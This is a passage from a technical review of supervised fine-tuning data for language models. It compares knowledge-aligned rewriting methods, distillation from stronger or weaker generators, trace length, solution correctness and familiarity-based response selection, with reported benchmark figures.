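*Recall Rewrite*, the main proposal of Becker and colleagues, questions the model instead. GPT-5-mini splits the response into claims, sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions, and writes five questions about each of the others. The target model, before any SFT, answers each question twice at temperature 0.5. GPT-5-mini then judges whether each answer entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. Let $e_j$ be the number of answers to question $j$ that entail the claim and $d_j$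 the number that contradict it. The claim counts as known if

$$\#\{j : e_j \geq 1\} \geq 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \#\{j : d_j \geq 1\} \leq 2$$

The answers to at least two questions must entail the claim, and the answers to at most two may contradict it. The first condition guards against a question that reveals its own answer. The second allows for vague questions with more than one right answer.

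Suppose that a training response says that the lighthouse at Tarn Point, an invented place, opened in 1874. The probing might go as follows.

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Any entail? | Any contradict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did the Tarn Point lighthouse open? | 1874 | 1874 | Yes | No |
| When did the lamp at Tarn Point first shine? | 1874 | 1869 | Yes | Yes |
| Which lighthouse opened in 1874? | Tarn Point | Cape Ross | Yes | Yes |
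| How old was the Tarn Point lighthouse in 1900? | 26 years | Several decades | Yes | No |
| In which century did the lighthouse open? | The nineteenth | The nineteenth | No | No |

Four questions have an answer that entails the claim and two have an answer that contradicts it, so the claim stays. The answers to the last question are correct but too vague to entail the date. If one of them had been "the twentieth", three questions would have had a contradicting answer and the claim would have failed, even though half of the ten answers entailed it. GPT-5-mini would then have rewritten the response without the date, or replaced it with a refusal if too little information remained.

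When Becker and colleagues applied the method to 3,467 Open Assistant responses, Qwen3-4B-Base passed on 79% of the claims that required knowledge. It failed, for example, on the true claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. In all ten answers the model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of mass and energy combined. The rewriter removed the 85% claim and left the rest of the response unchanged.

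Some removals were mistakes. For example, the model gave the right year in nine of ten answers about when Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. But the questions also asked for the city, and the model answered three of them with the wrong one, so the claim failed. About 19% of the removed claims had no contradicting answers and failed only because the judge found too few answers that entailed them.

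### How the methods compare

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on each version of the Open Assistant data and asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. They also tested the models on WildHalu, which covers 500 people, places, products and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The first four columns of figures below are for the biographies.

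| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore | FActScore on WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (standard SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 | 74.4 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 | 74.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 | 79.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 | 78.3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 | 84.1 |

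Recall Rewrite's score of 76.4 is misleading on its own, because this version of FActScore counts a refusal as a fully supported response. The 252 refusals contribute 50.4 points, and the 248 biographies the model wrote, which average about 52%, contribute the other 26. The number of supported claims fell by about half.

The share of claims supported, which leaves out refusals, rose from 36.0% with standard SFT to 56.2% with Recall Rewrite. But Recall Rewrite's model skipped the obscure people, so Becker and colleagues also compared the models on the 248 people whom both answered about. Standard SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per person, and Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 and 8.0. The share of true claims on these people therefore rose from about 48.5% to 56.3%. This accounts for about 8 points of the overall improvement, and the other 12 come from declining the harder cases.

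Most of the Recall Rewrite model's refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people it declined to describe, fewer than 40% of the standard SFT model's claims were true. For example, the standard SFT model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision. Based on the averages, the refusals left out about 1,400 true claims and 5,100 false ones. The refusals on WildHalu were less accurate. The standard SFT model was mostly right on 8 of the 55 subjects that the Recall Rewrite model declined, including the drug Lovenox, about which it made 21 claims, all correct.

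UNIT-cut looks better when coverage is also considered, because it kept almost all of the supported claims while raising their share by 9 points. Becker and colleagues also trained a Recall Rewrite model with 100 refusals in the data instead of 302. This model refused only 66 biographies, its FActScore fell to 49.7, and 43.9% of its claims were supported, slightly less than for UNIT-cut. Much of Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies therefore depends on having enough refusals in the training data. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite kept a small lead in the share of supported claims, 82.8% against 81.2%.

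OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Recall Rewrite raised the biography score from 35.2 to 56.6, refusals from 3 to 120, and the share of claims supported from 37.3% to 47.3%. The number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730. The institute's OLMo 3 Instruct, after preference training and reinforcement learning, refused 229 biographies but still produced 4,860 supported claims, 51.8% of its total. That model was trained on far more data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the methods, but it shows that a model can refuse often without losing so many correct facts.

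Refusal training also affected prompts that had nothing to do with facts. In 7 of the 302 refusals in the training data, the rewriter refused even though no claim had failed, including one for the prompt "Tell me a funny joke!". The trained model then refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of instruction-following. Most of the 30 asked for creative writing or opinions, and the refusals account for the whole drop in the model's score, from 57.5% to 54.3%. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding the rewriter to refuse when it has removed nothing. *Know the Unknown* (2025) instead uses a second training stage to reinforce instruction-following after the model has learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

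The gain was clearer on questions about made-up concepts. Recall Rewrite's model declined 66% of them, compared with 44% under standard SFT. However, 29% of its refusals were to answerable questions, up from 21%. Its average score on four general benchmarks fell by less than a point.

Probing and rewriting the dataset cost about $44 in GPT-5-mini fees. At that rate, a million responses of similar length would cost about $12,700, plus the compute for the target model to answer ten times per claim. Becker and colleagues consider the method too expensive for large datasets unless probing becomes cheaper.

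### Varying the share of known claims

The training sets produced by the methods above differ in style, length and number of refusals, as well as in how many unknown claims they contain. To isolate the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. In the first set, every claim that required knowledge was known to Qwen 3 4B. In the second, half of these claims in each answer were known, and in the third, none were. The last three columns of the table are for biographies.

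| Known claims in training answers | Claims per answer | Refusals | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

The fully known set produced a much more cautious model. All three sets contained the same number of refusals, so refusals alone are not enough to make a model decline. The questions answered in training apparently also have to be ones the model knows about. If the answers also contain unknown claims, the refusals don't correspond to a difference the model can detect. This agrees with the experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which a model trained on randomly placed refusals declined familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often.

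It is harder to explain why the 50% and 0% sets gave nearly the same results. If harm rose steadily with the share of unknown claims, the 50% set should have fallen between the other two. Part of the reason is probably that the researchers kept as many claims from each response as the target ratio allowed. For a response with eight known claims and three unknown ones, the 0% version keeps the three unknown claims, and the 50% version adds three known ones. Whenever a response has more known than unknown claims, the two versions therefore contain the same unknown claims. On average, the answers in the two sets differed by only 1.2 claims.

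A threshold could also produce this result. In the 50% set, every answer that draws on stored knowledge includes something the model does not know, so the model may learn to continue past what it knows, just as it would from the 0% set. A set in which half the answers were fully known and half fully unknown would help separate these explanations. The experiment also does not control for the number of claims, as Becker and colleagues point out, and it covers only one model and one dataset.

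WildHalu gave a similar result. The share of claims supported was 84.7% with fully known answers, 78.7% with half and 79.0% with none.

### Why FLAME worked once and then failed

FLAME gained almost 5 points on biographies with Llama 2 70B and lost 0.7 with Qwen 3 4B, although both experiments used Open Assistant prompts. Model size is the most likely reason. A model trained on its own responses learns to answer as it did when it wrote them, so its accuracy at that point limits its gain. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B five example biographies, it scored 53.1 before any fine-tuning. Standard SFT reduced this to 44.7, and FLAME recovered about half of the loss. In the pilot study, the 7B model scored 39.1 before training and 37.9 after training on its own biographies. If SFT does not make Qwen 3 4B less accurate, there is no loss for FLAME to recover.

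The results for Evidence Rewrite support this explanation, as they suggest that false claims in the small model's own writing caused at least part of the damage. Evidence Rewrite starts from the same kind of response as FLAME but removes the claims that Wikipedia does not support. It scored 39.9, or 36.7 without the step that asks the model for a longer response, while FLAME scored 33.4.

Other differences could have contributed. Lin and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt, while Becker and colleagues replaced each human response with a single sample. They also used different classifiers to pick out fact-seeking prompts, different judges and different sets of people. No one has compared a large and a small model under the same conditions.

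### Changing the loss instead of the data

Rewriting removes a doubtful claim from the training text. The method in *PRISM*, from Tencent, leaves the text as it is and weakens what the model learns from the claim. Each sentence of a response receives a risk score between 0 and 1, which is higher when its facts have weaker support. A sentence that relies on an earlier one takes on the earlier sentence's risk if that is higher. Training then adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

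$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{t} \alpha_t \big(-\log(1 - p_t)\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the training token at position $t$, and $N$ is the number of tokens that state facts. The penalty grows as $p_t$ rises, so it opposes the SFT loss. The weight $\alpha_t$ equals the risk $r$ if the token states a fact, is already the model's most probable token, and would remain so after its probability is multiplied by $1 - r$ and the other tokens share the lost probability. Otherwise, $\alpha_t$ is zero.

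Suppose the training token has probability 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2. At a risk of 0.2, the training token falls to 0.56 and the runner-up rises to about 0.29, so the training token is still ahead and the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.5, they move to 0.35 and about 0.43, so the runner-up is ahead and the penalty does not apply. At a risk of 1, the training token's probability falls to zero, so the penalty never applies. The penalty therefore restrains overconfidence in moderately doubtful claims but does not act on the most doubtful ones.

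The risk score measures how well supported a claim is, which differs from knowledge alignment because a well-supported claim may still be unknown to the target model. The target model's probabilities affect the size of the penalty and the outcome of the two tests, but not the risk score.

The researchers trained three models on real users' prompts with responses from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than any of the three. They compared PRISM with two other methods. NOVA discards whole examples that are unfamiliar to the target model, which it identifies partly by comparing each response with ten of the model's own. SEAL adds a rejection token to the vocabulary, to which the model can assign probability when it cannot support the training token. The figures are averages over three factual tests.

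| Target model | Standard SFT | SEAL | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 72.9 |

PRISM had the highest average for all three models, but its gain over standard SFT was 0.5 to 2.8 points. Unlike the biographies, these tests measure accuracy when the model has reference text. In the two question-answering tests, each question came with five retrieved passages. A model can improve on such tests by using the passages better, without becoming more careful about what it states from memory.

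The researchers report that a larger $\lambda$ improves factual accuracy but reduces general ability, but their results on Qwen3-4B fit this only loosely. The average factual score was between 73.7 and 74.5 for four values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1, compared with 74.0 without the penalty. The IFEval score dropped from 60.8 to 53.4 at 0.01, where the penalty is almost negligible, and rose to 63.4 at 0.1. Such large changes from such small penalties suggest that much of the variation comes from differences between training runs.

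## Does a stronger generator write better training data?

A stronger model's responses are more likely to contain facts that the target model hasn't learned, which is the risk that knowledge-aligned SFT tries to remove. Reasoning problems are different, because the prompt usually contains the necessary information and the response shows how to use it. A strong generator makes fewer mistakes on these problems and can demonstrate methods that the target model would almost never produce itself.

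### Where strong generators succeed

The best-known success is DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025. Through reinforcement learning, R1 learned to write long *reasoning traces*, the working a model produces before its final answer, in which it checks earlier steps and tries other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a first version, trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek then distilled R1 into several smaller models, which outperformed their original instruction-tuned counterparts. The distilled versions of Qwen 32B and Llama 70B also beat OpenAI's o1-mini at mathematics and programming. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that distillation worked better than running the same reinforcement learning on a small model directly. A likely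 reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward methods that a model sometimes tries, and small models rarely try the ones in R1's traces.

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) had the large open model Kimi K3 explain 40,000 recorded chemical reactions, then trained Qwen3-8B on the explanations. Qwen3-8B's accuracy at predicting the product of a new reaction rose from 1.2% to 31.0%. Showing it a few worked examples before this training had corrected the format of most of its answers but left accuracy at 1–2%, so the training taught it more than the format.

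These responses were labelled, however. Kimi K3 saw the recorded product of each reaction while writing its explanation, and the target model trained on that product as the final answer. This helps explain how a stronger target model, Qwen3.8-27B, overtook its generator after training on the same traces. Kimi K3 scored 57.4% on the test reactions when it could not see the products. The dataset often omits the chemical that drives a reduction or oxidation, and in such cases Kimi K3 usually concluded that no reaction occurs, although it could explain the change when it saw the product.

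*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares three commercial generators on the same small target model, Llama-3.2-3B. The tests are GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash traces | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 traces | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini traces | 54.8% | 14.8% |

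On GSM8K, the traces added about 50 points over the answers alone, whichever model wrote them. On MATH, they added 1 to 5 points. The GPT traces were best for GSM8K and the Claude traces were best for MATH, so the best generator depended on the test.

### Copying style without ability

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT were less successful than they looked. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, much of it from conversations users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's responses at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

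The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time afterwards. A second ChatGPT response to the same prompt also used a list 83% of the time. The share of LLaMA's responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, which probably made errors harder for raters to notice.

Gudibande and colleagues also generated a narrower dataset by asking ChatGPT for 6,000 short factual questions and answers modelled on Natural Questions, a test built from real search queries.

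| Training data | LLaMA 7B on Natural Questions | LLaMA 13B on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow data closed more than half of the gap for the 13B model. Both datasets came from the same generator, so the choice of prompts and the form of the answers made the difference. The 6,000 generated questions are unlikely to have contained many of the test answers. They more probably taught the models to answer briefly from what they already knew, as in Schulman's account of fine-tuning. The test also requires an exact match with a reference answer, so a correct but chatty reply could lose marks. The later successes with reasoning traces resemble the narrow experiment, because the training problems and the tests were of the same kind.

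### Comparing twenty generators

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave the same 100,000 instructions to 20 generators and trained five small base models (1.5 to 4 billion parameters) on the responses. They tested the trained models on two benchmarks in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

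Larger generators often produced worse results than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 2 9B beat Gemma 2 27B for almost every base model, Llama 3.1 70B beat the 405B version, and Qwen2.5 7B beat Qwen2.5 32B. But Qwen2.5 72B was one of the two best generators overall, so smaller generators aren't always better. In a separate comparison on one 4B base model, training on GPT-4's responses gave an average score of 5.7%, compared with 16.2% for Qwen2.5 72B and 14.9% for Gemma 2 9B. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did badly because its responses were shorter and the judges prefer longer ones. But GPT-4 also came last on the measure that corrects for length, so length is probably only part of the reason.

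Their explanation for these results is compatibility. They compare a large generator's responses to a college textbook given to a primary school pupil, and define a *Compatibility-Adjusted Reward* (CAR) to predict which generator will work best without training on each one:

$$\text{CAR}(\mathcal{D}, \theta) = \frac{r(\mathcal{D})}{1 + \beta\, L(\mathcal{D}, \theta)}$$

Here $r(\mathcal{D})$ is the average score that a reward model gives to the generator's responses, and $L(\mathcal{D}, \theta)$ is the base model's average loss on them before training. The constant $\beta$, which Xu and colleagues set to 3, determines how much a high loss lowers a generator's CAR. If generator A has an average reward of 10 and a loss of 1, and generator B has a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.8, then A's CAR is $10/4 = 2.5$ and B's is $9/3.4 \approx 2.65$. B therefore ranks higher, although its average reward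 is slightly lower.

CAR predicted the order of the generators well, with an average rank correlation of 0.889, where 1 would be a perfect match. The reward score alone reached 0.871, so the compatibility term added little. Most of the improvement came from one base model, Qwen2.5-3B, for which the correlation rose from 0.746 to 0.811, while for Llama 3.2 3B it fell slightly. The reward score separated strong families of generators from weak ones well, but within a family it mostly rose with size, so it missed the cases in which a smaller generator was better. The best and most direct evidence for compatibility is that Gemma 2 2B learned more from its own instruction-tuned version than from any other generator, including all the larger ones.

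### Long traces and small models

Xu and colleagues kept the instructions the same, but their generators differed in knowledge, style and length. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating length in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They collected long traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a conventional model of the same size. They kept only MATH problems that both models had solved, so the two training sets had the same problems, all answered correctly. They then compared a large and a small generator, Qwen2.5 72B and 3B, in the same way. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests.

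| Target model | Long traces | Short traces | 72B generator | 3B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Models of up to 3B parameters did better with short traces, while models of 7B and above did better with long ones. Four Llama models showed the same pattern. Of the ten models that Li and colleagues trained, only the three smallest, with 1.5B parameters or fewer, did better with a small generator.

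QwQ's traces also differ in style from ordinary solutions. After training on long traces or a large generator's responses, the tokens that changed most in rank were words such as "wait" and "But". Small models could pick up these habits without using them well. After training on long traces, the 3B model wrote an average of 3,385 tokens per answer, compared with 576 after short ones, and in one example it repeated the same thoughts without stopping.

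Li and colleagues' remedy, *mixed distillation*, combines one part long traces with four parts short. Trained on this mixture, the 3B Qwen model scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone, and wrote about 1,250 tokens per answer. It scored 45.8 when trained on a mixture of the large and small generators' responses in the same proportion. Llama 3.2 3B also gained about 2 points from each mixture. Some of the tests are very small, though. Of the 2.5 points the Qwen model gained over training on short traces alone, 1.5 came from solving three more of the 40 problems in one competition.

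Small models may struggle with long traces partly because they lack knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialised in mathematics, lost much less from them than the general model of the same size. But specialised training gives a model practice in reasoning as well as knowledge, so this comparison does not separate the two. In the chemistry experiment, the result also depended heavily on the target model. The 27B model ended far ahead of the 8B model after training on identical traces, though the two differ in both size and pre-training.

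### Do newer models still prefer short traces?

In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested the effect of trace length on newer models. They generated about 283,000 correct traces from each of Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, then had Llama 3.3 70B shorten every trace to roughly 14% or 21% of its original length, depending on the generator. This changed the length but kept the problem, the answer and the original reasoning the same. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning all of the target model's weights.

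| Target model | Qwen, full traces | Qwen, shortened | gpt-oss, full traces | gpt-oss, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 53.2% | 48.1% | 57.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 66.5% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.6% | 83.4% | 86.6% | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 77.6% |

Full traces were better than shortened ones in every case, even for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. With Qwen's traces, the gap for that model was 5 points, partly because it failed to finish 23% of its answers after training on the shortened ones. With a second rewriting model, Ministral 14B, the gap was 3 points. For the 9B model, shortening the traces lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points but made the answers several times shorter.

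Several differences could explain the conflict with Li and colleagues' results. Griot and colleagues used nearly 40 times as many training problems, most of them multiple-choice questions in medicine. Their short traces were summaries, which can leave out steps that a small model needs, whereas Li and colleagues used complete solutions that were originally short. The pre-training data for newer base models may also have included long generated reasoning. Small models can evidently learn from long traces, but nobody has shown which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

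Trace length is also a poor guide to choosing a generator, even though shortening a given trace lowered accuracy. The traces from gpt-oss-120B were about half as long as those from Qwen3.5-397B, a model with more than three times as many parameters. The two models solved almost the same number of problems, yet training on the full gpt-oss traces gave equal or better results for every target model.

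### Several cheap samples for the price of one

A strong generator also costs more to run, so the same budget buys fewer responses. Generating one token takes about $2P$ arithmetic operations for a model with $P$ parameters. If two generators write solutions of equal length, the number of samples $S$ that each can produce per problem for the same cost satisfies

$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\, S_{\text{strong}}$$

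In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared training data from Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 9B, which can write three solutions with the compute the larger model needs for one. They discarded solutions with wrong final answers and trained three models on the rest. With equal compute for generation, all three were more accurate on MATH when trained on the 9B model's data, by about 2% to 6% in relative terms. Even the 27B model improved more from training on the 9B model's solutions than on its own. But when each generator wrote one solution per problem, the 27B model's data was better.

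The weaker generator solved more of the problems at least once and found more distinct solutions to each. To measure these effects separately, Bansal and colleagues started with 30 samples per problem from the 9B model, then kept only one correct solution for each problem it had solved. Accuracy after fine-tuning fell, even though the data covered the same problems. It fell further when they took only a single sample per problem, which left fewer problems solved. Both solving more problems and having varied solutions to each helped, although the first comparison also changed the number of distinct training examples.

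The weaker model's advantage was less certain without an answer key to filter out wrong solutions. More than 65% of the unfiltered Gemma solutions were wrong, and the stronger model's data became slightly better. With two of Google's commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much cheaper Flash, 40% to 48% of the unfiltered solutions were wrong, and Flash's data was still better at the same price. For two of the three target models, training on five unfiltered Flash solutions per problem worked better than training on 35. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of wrong solutions among the 35, but the expected share of wrong solutions is the same in both sets, so something else probably contributed.

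The cost formula also needs adjusting for reasoning models, because their traces vary widely in length. A small model that writes twice as many tokens per solution as a large one loses half its cost advantage. At August 2024 prices, Flash could write 35 solutions for the price of one from Pro. That ratio depends on commercial pricing as much as on computing cost.

### How much does correctness matter?

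In Microsoft AI's experiment with its own model's traces, keeping those with wrong final answers did little harm. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) trained some models only on traces with wrong final answers. Gemma 2 27B wrote solutions to MATH problems, and an answer checker sorted them into correct and wrong. The researchers then trained separate copies of Gemma 2 2B on the correct solutions, the wrong solutions, and the human-written solutions that come with the dataset.

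They also had the 27B model write deliberately flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct ones in different proportions. The table includes the 2B model's initial loss on each set as a measure of how close the set is to the model's own writing.

| Training solutions | Starting loss | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.86 | 17% |
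| Generated, correct answers | 0.57 | 23% |
| Generated, wrong answers | 0.58 | 19% |
| Generated, 25% deliberately flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| Generated, 50% deliberately flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| Generated, 75% deliberately flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| Generated, 100% deliberately flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

Generated solutions with wrong answers were slightly more useful for training than correct human ones. Chandra and colleagues conclude that closeness to the model's own distribution can matter as much as correctness, or more. The table also supports the reading that sound reasoning matters a lot when closeness barely varies. All six generated sets had nearly the same starting loss, but accuracy ranged from 8% to 23% depending on how sound the reasoning was. After training on the fully flawed set, the model scored below the 12% it achieved without training.

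Whether a solution's final answer is correct is a poor measure of how sound its reasoning is. The researchers read ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with correct answers from the 27B model. Six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of the ten with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of these four, the model counted some combinations of courses twice and still reached the correct total of 9. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) stops a small reasoning model's failed attempts at intermediate points and estimates how often the model would answer correctly from there. The chance was high at many of those points, so the attempts contained useful work before they went wrong. Bansal and colleagues found that the weaker generator's data contained more correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, but models trained on it did not reason incorrectly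 any more often.

To test the effect of wording, Chandra and colleagues had the 27B model paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for the 2B model and from 30% to 37% for Gemma 2 9B, the 9B model's best result with any set. This comes close to isolating style, since the solutions stayed correct. But perplexity fell only from 4.00 to 3.87, which is small for such a gain, and a strong model may also make the steps clearer while paraphrasing.

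Correctness mattered far more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach an exact target. Models trained on correct solutions solved 34% to 38% of the test puzzles, compared with 16% to 21% for models trained on wrong ones. The wrong solutions followed the rules of the puzzle, so a model could still learn from them what a valid attempt looks like. Before training, none of the models could solve these puzzles without examples.

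The benefit of wrong solutions also depends on how much the target model has left to learn. Qwen2.5-1.5B already solved 53% of the MATH problems and gained little on them from training on either correct or wrong solutions, but it improved on Countdown with both. Most of today's base models are better at mathematics than Gemma 2 2B, so they probably gain less from wrong solutions to standard problems.

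## How can one tell which responses suit a given model?

A developer often has several correct responses to the same prompt, either from different generators or sampled repeatedly from one. Training a copy of the target model on each set of responses would show which suits it best, but this takes many times the compute of a single training run. Researchers have proposed several methods for predicting the result from the target model's probabilities instead. The Compatibility-Adjusted Reward was an early attempt, although most of its accuracy came from its reward model.

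### The familiarity hypothesis

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, proposed that a model learns better from responses it already finds likely. They call this *familiarity* and measure it by perplexity. Suppose that a model gives the four tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The perplexity is

$$(0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.25)^{-1/4} = 64^{1/4} \approx 2.8$$

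so the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on up to 1,000 problems from each of five datasets, including GSM8K, the algebra part of MATH, and ECQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions. For a self-generated set, Mistral made five attempts at each problem, and the researchers kept one correct answer, if any.

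| Training responses for Mistral 7B | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 18.5% | 50.4% |
| Human-written | 43.4% | 20.6% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 59.7% | 30.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 27.7% | 71.4% |
| Mistral's own correct answers | 44.9% | 25.7% | 58.6% |

Both target models gave the human responses a higher average perplexity than the generated ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But Mistral's own answers, which should have been the most familiar to it, worked much less well as training data than GPT-4's. The self-generated set left out every problem that Mistral failed five times, so it was smaller and easier. On ECQA, many of its answers also reached the right option through unsound reasoning.

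Generated responses tend to be longer and more detailed than human ones, which could explain their advantage even if familiarity plays no part. GPT-4's algebra solutions averaged 329 tokens, compared with 162 for the human solutions. However, more detail did not always help. Mistral's accuracy fell from 30.2% to 23.9% when it was fine-tuned on more detailed step-by-step solutions from GPT-4, which averaged 452 tokens.

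To vary familiarity while keeping the meaning the same, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then sorted the versions by perplexity. The table shows the results for Mistral.

| Training responses | GSM8K perplexity | GSM8K accuracy | Algebra perplexity | Algebra accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, lower perplexity | 2.20 | 60.0% | 2.10 | 30.3% |
| GPT-4, higher perplexity | 5.58 | 54.7% | 4.66 | 23.1% |
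| Claude, lower perplexity | 2.36 | 58.6% | 2.24 | 27.7% |
| Claude, higher perplexity | 5.96 | 49.4% | 8.98 | 21.8% |

Across both target models and three datasets, training on the lower-perplexity set gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons, though in one the difference was only 0.1 points. This is the paper's best evidence for the hypothesis. However, the accuracies for Claude's lower-perplexity sets are all identical to those for its original answers, so the comparison was probably between originals and paraphrases. Paraphrasing can introduce mistakes and awkward wording as well as unfamiliar words, and any of these could have lowered accuracy.

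In another experiment, GPT-4 corrected the target model's own answers with as few changes as possible. For Mistral, the corrected answers had an average perplexity of 2.47, compared with 3.81 for answers GPT-4 wrote itself. Mistral's average accuracy over the five datasets was 46.8% after training on either set. Ren and colleagues count this as evidence that familiarity helps, because they would expect the corrected answers to be less well reasoned than GPT-4's. But when GPT-4 corrected Llama 2's answers instead, the results were much less familiar to Mistral, with a perplexity of 3.51, and training on them gave almost the same average accuracy, 46.9%.

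### Keeping the most likely response

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, turned the idea into a selection rule called GRAPE. For each instruction $x_i$, a developer collects a pool of responses $\mathcal{R}_i$ from various generators, runs the base model over each response once, and keeps the most likely one:

$$y_i^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{R}_i} \; p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x_i)$$

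Here $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's parameters before SFT. In one test, the researchers took about 350,000 instructions from the training data of two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, and about a million existing responses to them. They trained three base models on one response per instruction. The scores average six measures of knowledge, mathematics, programming and conversation.

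| Response kept | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Most likely (GRAPE) | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |

The original results label the first row "Highest", apparently by mistake, since the experiment's description lists a lowest-probability baseline that no other row matches. GRAPE also beat training on all million responses, by 1.7 to 3.8 points. In a separate test on reasoning problems, where every candidate had passed an answer check, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.5 when trained on GRAPE's selection and 38.8 when trained on responses from Llama 3.1 405B alone. GRAPE's advantage therefore does not depend on likelihood filtering out wrong answers.

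Zhang and colleagues warn against taking the rule to its limit. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on MATH solutions from Llama 3.1 70B, had the fine-tuned model write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of Mistral on those. The second model's accuracy was 15.9%, compared with 18.2% for the first. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety, though the second set of solutions may also have contained more errors.

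### Likeness to the model's own answers

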